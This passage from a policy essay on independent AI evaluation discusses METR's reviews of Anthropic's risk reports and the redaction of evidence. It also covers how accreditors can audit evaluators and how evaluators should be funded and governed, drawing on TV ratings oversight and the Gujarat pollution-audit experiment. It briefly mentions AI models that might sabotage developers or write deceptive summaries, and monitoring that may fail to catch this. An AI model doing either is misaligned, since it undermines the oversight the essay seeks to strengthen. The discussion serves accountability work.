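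METR published its review of that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. They had begun before Anthropic offered the deeper access it announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and kept all their conclusions.

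Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

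So the withheld examples changed the reasons for the verdict more than the verdict itself. Those reasons matter a lot for the next model. If the risk is low because monitoring works, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to do much damage, it will probably rise with every release. A reader of only the public version could have agreed with the rating and still been too optimistic about the following year.

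In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues could not check whether the examples were typical, because they had only one document, written by the company they were assessing. Anthropic might have picked unusually bad examples to illustrate a problem, or left out worse ones.

METR had far better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

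This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic therefore cut nothing from a review based on one document, but cut most of the key evidence from a study based on eleven weeks inside the company. This doesn't necessarily mean it acted in bad faith. An evaluator with more access will see more confidential information, and its best evidence is likely to be confidential. Better access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusion more reliable but harder for the public to check.

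Readers lose more from redaction when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders now can't weigh. The benchmark evidence that METR could publish is also open to interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

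Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

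The public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but many readers would have imagined something like 1.3 or 1.5. A fact-checker with only the public version would have found no error in that sentence. After reading the private version, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

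An evaluator with other evidence can also confirm a conclusion that the developer has supported poorly, which an evaluator limited to the developer's evidence could only call unproven. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that one of its models posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

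### Settling disputes over access

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the evaluator write an access plan before testing begins. The plan would state the question, the system version, the methods, the evidence needed, and where and for how long the evaluator would have access. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. The evaluator could change the plan later but would have to record why, and its report would separate the planned tests from anything it found by exploring. This would stop an evaluator from running twenty analyses and presenting the most striking one as if it had planned it.

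For sensitive material, they suggest a "data vault", a controlled setting where the evaluator can read and analyse records but can't freely copy or keep them. European law already provides for something similar when researchers study large online platforms. Brundage and colleagues would let developers show certain information to only a few members of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. That could work for routine records, but if the developer's own model writes the summary, an evaluator checking whether that model deceives people would be relying on a summary that may itself be deceptive.

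Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, a developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative. An arbitrator would decide whether it was good enough, and the decision would bind both sides. This is fairer than leaving the decision to the developer, but it could be slow. A developer that wants to release a model in four weeks might gain a lot from a dispute that takes six. The arbitrator would need a deadline of days, or the power to let the evaluator read the disputed material in the vault during the dispute.

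Sometimes the organisation under evaluation doesn't have the evidence the evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software company to answer requests for data from its own system. The agency failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data, which delayed their work. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model could have the same problem, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with whoever evaluates a system built on their model.

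They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. Without it, an evaluator that lacks the records to show a failure may feel pushed to report that it found none, which rewards the developer for withholding records. Suppose a developer says its monitoring catches 95 percent of sabotage attempts but refuses to release the logs from three of the past twelve months. The evaluator could confirm the claim for nine months and report insufficient evidence for the year, since a pass would hide the missing logs and a fail would allege a failure it couldn't show.

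A finding of insufficient evidence needs consequences, though, or a developer with something to hide would readily accept one. A law that requires an evaluation before release could treat missing evidence as a reason to delay the release, unless the arbitrator found that the evidence did not exist and that the developer could not reasonably have collected it.

### What evaluators owe their accreditors

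An accreditor should have roughly the same access to an evaluator as MRC auditors have to a ratings firm. The list below applies that idea to AI evaluation.

| Record | What the accreditor could check | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Whether the tasks measure what the evaluator claims | Read a random sample on the evaluator's premises |
| Transcripts | Whether the model did what the evaluator reported | Remove customers' data and the developer's secrets |
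| Scoring code and instructions | Whether the evaluator scored the answers by its stated rules | Run the code on the evaluator's own machines |
| Failed and abandoned runs | Whether the evaluator left out inconvenient results | Share the reasons for failure without the full content |
| Correspondence with the developer | Whether the developer influenced the conclusions | Limit access to named staff |

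The accreditor doesn't need to read every transcript. If an evaluator has scored 5 percent of its transcripts wrongly, an accreditor that rescores 60 of them at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. The accreditor should draw the sample itself, because the evaluator could pick transcripts it had scored correctly.

Random samples are less useful for finding runs that the evaluator never mentioned. Software can number every run when it starts and record the number in a log that the evaluator can't edit. If a report covers runs 1 to 50 and 71 to 100, the accreditor can ask what happened to the other twenty. They may have crashed for innocent reasons, but the evaluator should have to explain them.

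The accreditor may also need to check that the evaluator didn't change its questions after seeing the answers. It can do this without holding a copy of the questions. Before testing starts, the evaluator runs the test file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint, and gives the accreditor the fingerprint. If the evaluator later changes even one word, the new file's fingerprint won't match the one the accreditor holds. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents outsiders from guessing a question and checking the guess against the fingerprint.

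Letting the accreditor inspect tests without keeping them also limits what hackers could steal from it. An accreditor that stored every evaluator's secret tests, along with transcripts from several developers' unreleased models, would be a very attractive target. Hackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a large amount of credit. In May, someone tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

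Some test items are too dangerous to publish. These may include the correct answers in a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus more transmissible. A biologist with a security clearance could check those answers, while the accreditor's ordinary staff check the sampling, the scoring and the log of runs. The public report could then give the amount by which the model's help raised novices' success rate, and leave out the steps they learned.

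An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret should still disclose its general method. Without seeing any questions, readers can learn how many tasks there were, who wrote them, how long skilled people took to complete them, and how the evaluator handled crashed runs. Publishing a few retired tasks would also help, because they show what kind of difficulty the test involves.

### Different reports for different readers

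Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each report, so that a secret in one part doesn't keep everybody from reading the rest.

| Reader | What the reader would get |
|---|---|
| The company under evaluation and the oversight body | The full report and record |
| A regulator or court | The same, when the company has to correct something |
| Arbitrators and expert panels | The parts that bear on the dispute |
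| A business that uses the developer's model | Findings about its own system, without the developer's secrets |
| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations |
| The public | A structured statement of scope, overall result and limitations |

Brundage and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which outsiders would get redacted reports and the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators would get full ones. Under either plan, someone outside the developer other than the evaluator could read the full record and see what the developer had cut. But more people would then hold the secret, and the 2004 leak shows the risk of giving full copies to anyone with a commercial stake in the result.

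In the public version, the evaluator should give the main reason for its conclusion and say whether the withheld evidence made it more or less confident, as well as listing the scope, result and limitations. With only those last three items, METR could have reported "low risk" and some general doubts in the October case without telling readers that it had little faith in the safeguards. A sentence such as "Evidence we cannot publish made us trust the monitoring less" would tell readers a great deal without giving a hacker much help.

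METR already does part of this. Its reports open with a statement about redactions, and saying that nothing important is missing can be as useful as admitting that something is. In its spring report on four developers, METR wrote that, apart from the cuts the report identified, the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR has seen what was cut.

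An evaluator that has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can also judge whether the cuts were reasonable. Anthropic gave METR both drafts for the pilot review, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A small further step would be to let the evaluator send a cut it disputes to an arbitrator, who could read the passage and decide whether it belonged to one of the agreed categories.

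Commercial redactions should also expire. Details of how a developer trained its newest model may help competitors a lot today and very little in two years, while instructions for making a weapon will still be dangerous. An oversight body could set a review date for every commercial redaction and publish the passage then, unless the developer showed that it still needed protection. Outside researchers could then check some of the evaluator's old judgements against the evidence behind them.

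## Who should pay evaluators, and who should judge them?

Even an evaluator that sees every record and publishes every result can slant its conclusions to please whoever pays it. Audience ratings have this problem in both funding and accreditation, because broadcasters and advertisers pay the firm whose figures they use to price their deals, and many of the same companies vote on whether the firm deserves accreditation.

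### How far opposed interests cancel out

In 2005 Susan Whiting, then Nielsen's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee that her clients made "competing and often conflicting demands". A ratings firm that favoured either the sellers or the buyers of advertising would anger the other side.

This gives some protection against errors in measuring the overall size of the audience, but less against other faults. Buyers and sellers both pay for the panel, so both may settle for a small one. Both also have an interest in keeping the ratings respectable. Gale Metzger told the senators that an agency doesn't want to tell advertisers it is spending their hundreds of millions on the basis of meaningless numbers, and a network doesn't want to tell them it is taking the money on that basis.

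Witnesses at the hearing disagreed about whether self-interest affects how MRC members vote. Kathy Crawford, who bought advertising time, said members always gave some weight to their own financial interests. Patrick Mullen of Tribune Broadcasting said that in his company's experience nobody had used the MRC for private gain, and that its mix of members kept people honest. Crawford wanted the new people meters and Mullen wanted the MRC to have power over them, so neither was neutral.

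The vote counts support some of Crawford's concern. Five media groups held 21 of the 92 votes in 2004. That is only 23 percent, but a minority that votes together can usually win if the other members don't. If those 21 vote together and each of the other 71 members is equally likely to vote either way, the five groups get what they want about 99 percent of the time. That falls to about 93 percent if all eight advertising agencies vote against them.

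The five groups didn't necessarily agree with each other, or even internally. According to the Independent Task Force on Television Measurement, NBC's five votes belonged to its network, its local stations, MSNBC, NBC Universal and Telemundo. A meter that found more cable viewing could help MSNBC and hurt the local stations. The MRC let one person cast at most two of a company's votes, so NBC had to send at least three people to use all five, though people with the same employer may still vote the same way.

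People also moved between the two sides. Ceril Shagrin, who chaired the MRC's television committee in 2005, had spent 27 years at Nielsen before joining the broadcaster Univision. John Dimling ran the ratings council in the 1980s and later became president of Nielsen Media Research. Such people know where a ratings firm's weaknesses probably are. They may also go easy on former colleagues or a possible future employer, and an outsider can't easily tell which effect is stronger.

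### Who was missing from the table

Viewers had no seat on the MRC, although ratings help decide which programmes survive. The task force proposed non-voting seats for consumer groups and other representatives of the public, and it wanted equal representation for buyers and sellers. In 2005 every member paid $10,500 a year, whatever its size, and one local television representative had barely heard of the MRC. The task force also wanted lower dues for small companies, which the MRC had introduced by 2009.

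Mergers had made the imbalance worse, because merged advertising agencies tended to keep a single seat, while media companies could keep one for each subsidiary.

Buyers had only observers at MRC board meetings as late as 1984, so the MRC would have had to build closer parity between buyers and sellers for the first time. The task force, however, believed that the MRC had started out with it.

The task force also had a conflict of interest. Nielsen had helped set it up, and Whiting told the senators that its purpose was to offset the need for Congress to get involved. The task force criticized the MRC while Nielsen was resisting a bill that would have given the MRC more power. Nielsen therefore had reason to welcome the vote counts, though they are still useful evidence.

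Metzger instead proposed showing audit reports to all of a ratings firm's clients, including those outside the MRC. He had done this with his own firm's reports. Small stations could then have judged a service without paying dues, though they wouldn't have gained a vote.

Nielsen also agreed to spend $2.5 million a year on research recommended by a council of 40 clients, chaired by a Ford executive. Nielsen still funded the research but gave up some control over what it studied.

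### When a ratings firm sells more than ratings

A firm can also have a conflict between its own products. Nielsen completed its $2.15 billion purchase of the advertising verifier DoubleVerify on 30 November 2026 (Manfredi, *Nielsen Closes $2.15 Billion DoubleVerify Acquisition*, 2026). The combined company was expected to have revenue of more than $4 billion (AdNews, *Nielsen to acquire DoubleVerify in $US2.15 billion deal*, 2026).

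Roseveare (2026), in *Nielsen acquires DoubleVerify for $2.15bn*, quotes DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, looking forward to "a single currency" that would score both an ad's audience and the quality of its surroundings. Customers might find that convenient. But suppose Nielsen reports 10 million impressions for a campaign and DoubleVerify finds that 5 percent of them came from bots. A separate DoubleVerify could win customers by announcing this, but if Nielsen owned it, the announcement would reflect badly on another of its owner's products.

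The two companies also serve both sides of the market. Nielsen lists advertisers, agencies, content creators and platforms among its users. It calls itself independent, which fairly describes its relationship with any one customer but not the relationship between its own services. The MRC can reduce this problem by continuing to audit the services separately and by checking how the companies handle conflicting results.

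Accountants faced a similar problem when they sold consulting to the companies they audited. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain non-audit services to those clients. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the same principle to IVOs, which could not sell advice or repairs to a developer they evaluated. An IVO should still be able to explain a fault in enough detail for the developer to fix it, as long as it doesn't charge for the fix.

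### India's ownership limits

India tried to separate ratings from the companies that depend on them. Government guidelines issued in January 2014 barred any company from holding 10 percent or more of a ratings agency if it also held 10 percent or more of a broadcaster, advertiser or advertising agency, and kept people in those businesses off a ratings agency's board.

The limit was a serious problem for TAM, then India's main television ratings firm. Nielsen and Kantar each owned half of it, and Kantar's parent company, WPP, also owned large advertising agencies. Kantar challenged the rule in court. BARC, which began publishing ratings in 2015, soon replaced TAM. The rule probably wasn't the only reason, because broadcasters had been unhappy with TAM for years and had helped create BARC.

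The change didn't make ratings independent of the industry. The broadcasters' association owns 60 percent of BARC, and associations of advertisers and agencies own 20 percent each. A limit on each company's stake can stop one network from controlling the ratings, but the networks could still control them together.

Ownership limits also discourage investors who understand the business. In July 2025 the government proposed dropping both the shareholding limit and the restriction on directors, and instead barring ratings agencies from consulting work that conflicted with their ratings. The change was meant to let more firms compete with BARC, but it could also have let a broadcaster own a firm that measured its rivals.

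### How AI developers and evaluators are connected

The best-known dispute over undisclosed funding in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch didn't disclose OpenAI's support until 20 December, in a short acknowledgement in a revised paper. That same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent on the test, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Most people noticed the disclosure only in January 2025, when it emerged that some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying.

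Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and it admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

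Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but the lower score isn't evidence of cheating, because that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December and Epoch used a newer set of problems. The secrecy still did harm, because readers couldn't take OpenAI's access into account when judging the December result, and the mathematicians couldn't consider it when deciding whether to help.

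Anthropic has been open about paying Accenture for evaluation, but that fee may be less of a problem than their other business together. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, the finding could hurt Accenture's own sales. A rule that covered only the evaluation fee would not address this conflict of interest.

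METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Relying on donations avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but a donor can have a stake in a developer too. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and gives money to AI safety groups. An evaluator that relies on donations should say which of its large donors hold shares in the companies it tests.

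People often move between evaluators and the AI industry because the field is small. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in 2024 and now leads AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing. Three of Epoch's researchers left in 2025 to start Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. A former employee may know where a developer hides its problems, but may also still own its shares. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer also has a reason to write a lenient report.

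### What the rules allow

California's SB 813, as printed by GovBuddy, lets an IVO charge the developer a reasonable market rate but bars fees that depend on the result. The IVO must also tell the state each year about changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

California's AB 1405 is more specific about jobs. According to the official digest carried by CalMatters, an auditor may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while taking part in the audit. Earlier drafts would also have barred an auditor from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee tightened these limits in 2025. The digest of the final law no longer includes either period, so an auditor could apparently start discussing a job with the developer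 as soon as the audit ends.

Illinois is stricter about money. Under SB 315, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest. A court might have to decide whether a consultancy has a financial interest in a developer if it earns money from the developer's products. The developer still hires the auditor each year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

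People in the field have proposed going further. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. They also recommend standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain work from the audits it recommends. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from Conrad Stosz of Transluce and his co-authors, barring anyone from evaluating a company if they or a close relative directly own its shares.

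| Rules | Payment | Shares and other financial ties | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Developer may pay market rates, but not by result | IVO must manage conflicts and report funding changes | No specific limit |
| AB 1405 | Digest mentions no rule on fees | No interest likely to impair independence | No job talks with the developer during the audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer may pay, but not by result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Legal summaries mention no limit |
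| Brundage and colleagues | Urgent search for alternatives to payment by the developer | Compulsory disclosure | A waiting period in both directions |
| Kalkar and colleagues | A pooled fund pays the evaluator | No direct shareholding, including by close relatives | No specific waiting period |

Banning payment by result doesn't remove an evaluator's largest incentive to report favorably, which is the prospect of being hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns a flat $2 million a year, and a critical report raises its chance of losing next year's contract from 10 to 50 percent. The report costs it $800,000 in expected revenue, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another.

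If a developer had to keep the same evaluator for three years and then switch to another, the evaluator would have much less to lose by being critical. It would still need protection against early dismissal.

Waiting periods shrink an already small pool of evaluators, because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for a developer. A narrower rule could stop former OpenAI staff from evaluating OpenAI for a year but let them evaluate Google straight away. They might still be biased for or against their former employer's rivals, but barring them from all evaluation would waste scarce skills. Shares in a developer are easier to deal with, since an evaluator can sell them or leave the project to a colleague.

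### The Gujarat experiment

Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can make a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories, about half of which were randomly assigned to it. The rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

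The new scheme changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new scheme were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully only under the new one. This suggests that the false reports resulted from incentives rather than a few dishonest auditors.

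Factories in the new scheme also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest average change, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This was probably because the scheme made the reports more accurate, so the regulator could act on them.

The MRC already uses part of this design by choosing the accountants who audit a ratings firm. The ratings firm itself is more like the old Gujarat auditors, since its customers choose and pay it. AI evaluation in 2026 also mostly resembles the old Gujarat system, though some evaluators refuse payment.

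The results may not carry over fully to AI. An engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again and get close to the right answer, but nobody can test as reliably whether a model would sabotage its developer. A second evaluator could repeat the tests on the same version of a model, which would catch invented or careless results but not a weakness in the tests themselves. Planting faults in a model would give a known answer to check evaluators against, but only for some kinds of fault.

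Random assignment also requires several auditors who can do the same job. If only one organisation can properly test a model's help with biological weapons, it will get every such assignment. And because the Gujarat scheme introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, the results don't show how much each contributed, so a legislature that adopted only the cheapest of them couldn't count on an 80 percent improvement.

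### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI similar to the Gujarat arrangement. The law would require developers to pay fees into a common fund. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund.

Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation and a price. A committee would reject plans that fell short on method, expertise or security, then compare the prices of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but couldn't pick the replacement.

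The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator had finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. An evaluator would earn no more for a favourable result or for finding extra failures. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Another part would pay for shared methods, training and grants to new evaluators.

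*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press, would have AI companies pay voluntarily into a common fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry group. This would need no new law and could start sooner, but a developer could leave after a bad report, and an industry group would help set up the fund. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board but can decide not to add more.

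The largest developers should be able to afford the cost. Suppose five companies, each with $5 billion in revenue, jointly pay for a fund of $100 million a year. Each would pay $20 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue. The same fee could ruin a small company, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale.

A more serious objection is that the fund would become the only important customer. An evaluator that upsets one developer today can work for another, but one that upset the fund's administrator could lose nearly all its work. The administrator might come to prefer evaluators that finish on time and cause no trouble. Kalkar and colleagues' rules on published criteria, fixed terms and disclosure of conflicts would help, and so would an appeal to somebody outside the fund. Donors should also stay free to pay for work that the administrator turns down.

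Payment in stages creates a different difficulty, because the administrator would have trouble telling a thorough report from a poor one that met every milestone. Kalkar and colleagues want to keep findings from the administrator so that it stays impartial. A separate oversight body would review some evaluations afterwards and could stop an evaluator from getting new work. But that body would also have approved the evaluator, so it might be slow to admit a mistake.

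Industry fees can also create deadline pressure. Kalkar and colleagues point to the American drug regulator, which has charged companies for reviews since 1992 and in return agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. Developers that release a new model every two months would probably ask for tight deadlines too. A law could set a minimum time for testing as well as a maximum.

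The fund also wouldn't stop an evaluator's staff from hoping for a job with the developer, so it would need rules on employment. Some of the people proposing it work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could benefit from guaranteed funding. Their case for separating payment from choice is still strong, and the Gujarat results support it. A sensible trial could start with compliance audits, because several firms could compete for them, and leave the most specialised safety tests until more evaluators can do them.

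### Who should sit on the board?

Separating evaluators from developers' money would achieve little if developers controlled the body that accredited the evaluators. Crawford raised this problem in 2005, arguing that if the MRC's decisions had legal force, nobody with a direct stake in them should be a member. She then asked who would choose the new members and whom they would report to.

No group with enough knowledge to judge AI evaluators is free of interests. The biases below are inferences from each group's position.

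| Group | What it would add | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Knowledge of the models and the cost of testing | Towards cheap, lenient evaluation, or rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Evaluators | Knowledge of how tests go wrong | Towards their own methods and against newcomers |
| Business customers | Experience of using the models | Towards reliability in their own work, with less concern for harm to outsiders |
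| Insurers | Money at stake when a model causes harm | Towards losses their policies cover |
| Government officials | Public authority | Towards the priorities of the current government |
| Academic researchers | Skill in judging methods | Towards their own research, and towards companies that give them grants or access |
| Public-interest groups | A voice for people who might be harmed | Towards the causes and donors that support them |

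Insurers' role would be closest to that of advertisers in audience ratings, because a lenient test could cost them money. But they would be poor guardians against a catastrophe, because a policy normally caps what the insurer pays, however large the damage.

Rivalry among developers would give only limited protection, because a lenient evaluator could suit them all. The working groups under SB 813 are a more suitable place for developers, because their engineers can explain why a proposed test won't work but don't decide who gets to run it.

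Developers could win most votes with a minority of the seats. If they held five of fifteen seats and voted together, while the other ten members were each equally likely to vote either way, they would win about 95 percent of simple majority votes. Requiring ten votes to accredit an evaluator would cut their chance of getting a lenient one accredited to about 62 percent, but they could then block a strict one with only one more vote. Giving developers no votes would avoid both problems.

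The MRC keeps ratings firms off its board and can do without their expertise because its members employ plenty of audience researchers. AI has fewer outside experts, so evaluators are harder to leave out. An accreditor could let a specialist in biological risks vote on evaluators of cyberattacks, if the two don't compete for work, and require evaluators to sit out decisions about their direct rivals. Evaluators might still trade favours, so they should hold only a small minority of seats.

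Business customers, insurers, researchers and public representatives could hold most of the votes on the board, with no group large enough to decide a case alone. Different bodies should appoint them for fixed terms, and each member should disclose shares, grants and recent employers. The board should publish each member's vote and a short reason for it. Members may then vote to please whoever appointed them, but outsiders could at least see the pattern in their votes.

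The public representatives would need votes, which those in the task force's plan lacked, and the accreditor should pay them for their time. A large insurer can give an employee two weeks to read a 400-page audit, but a small consumer group probably can't.
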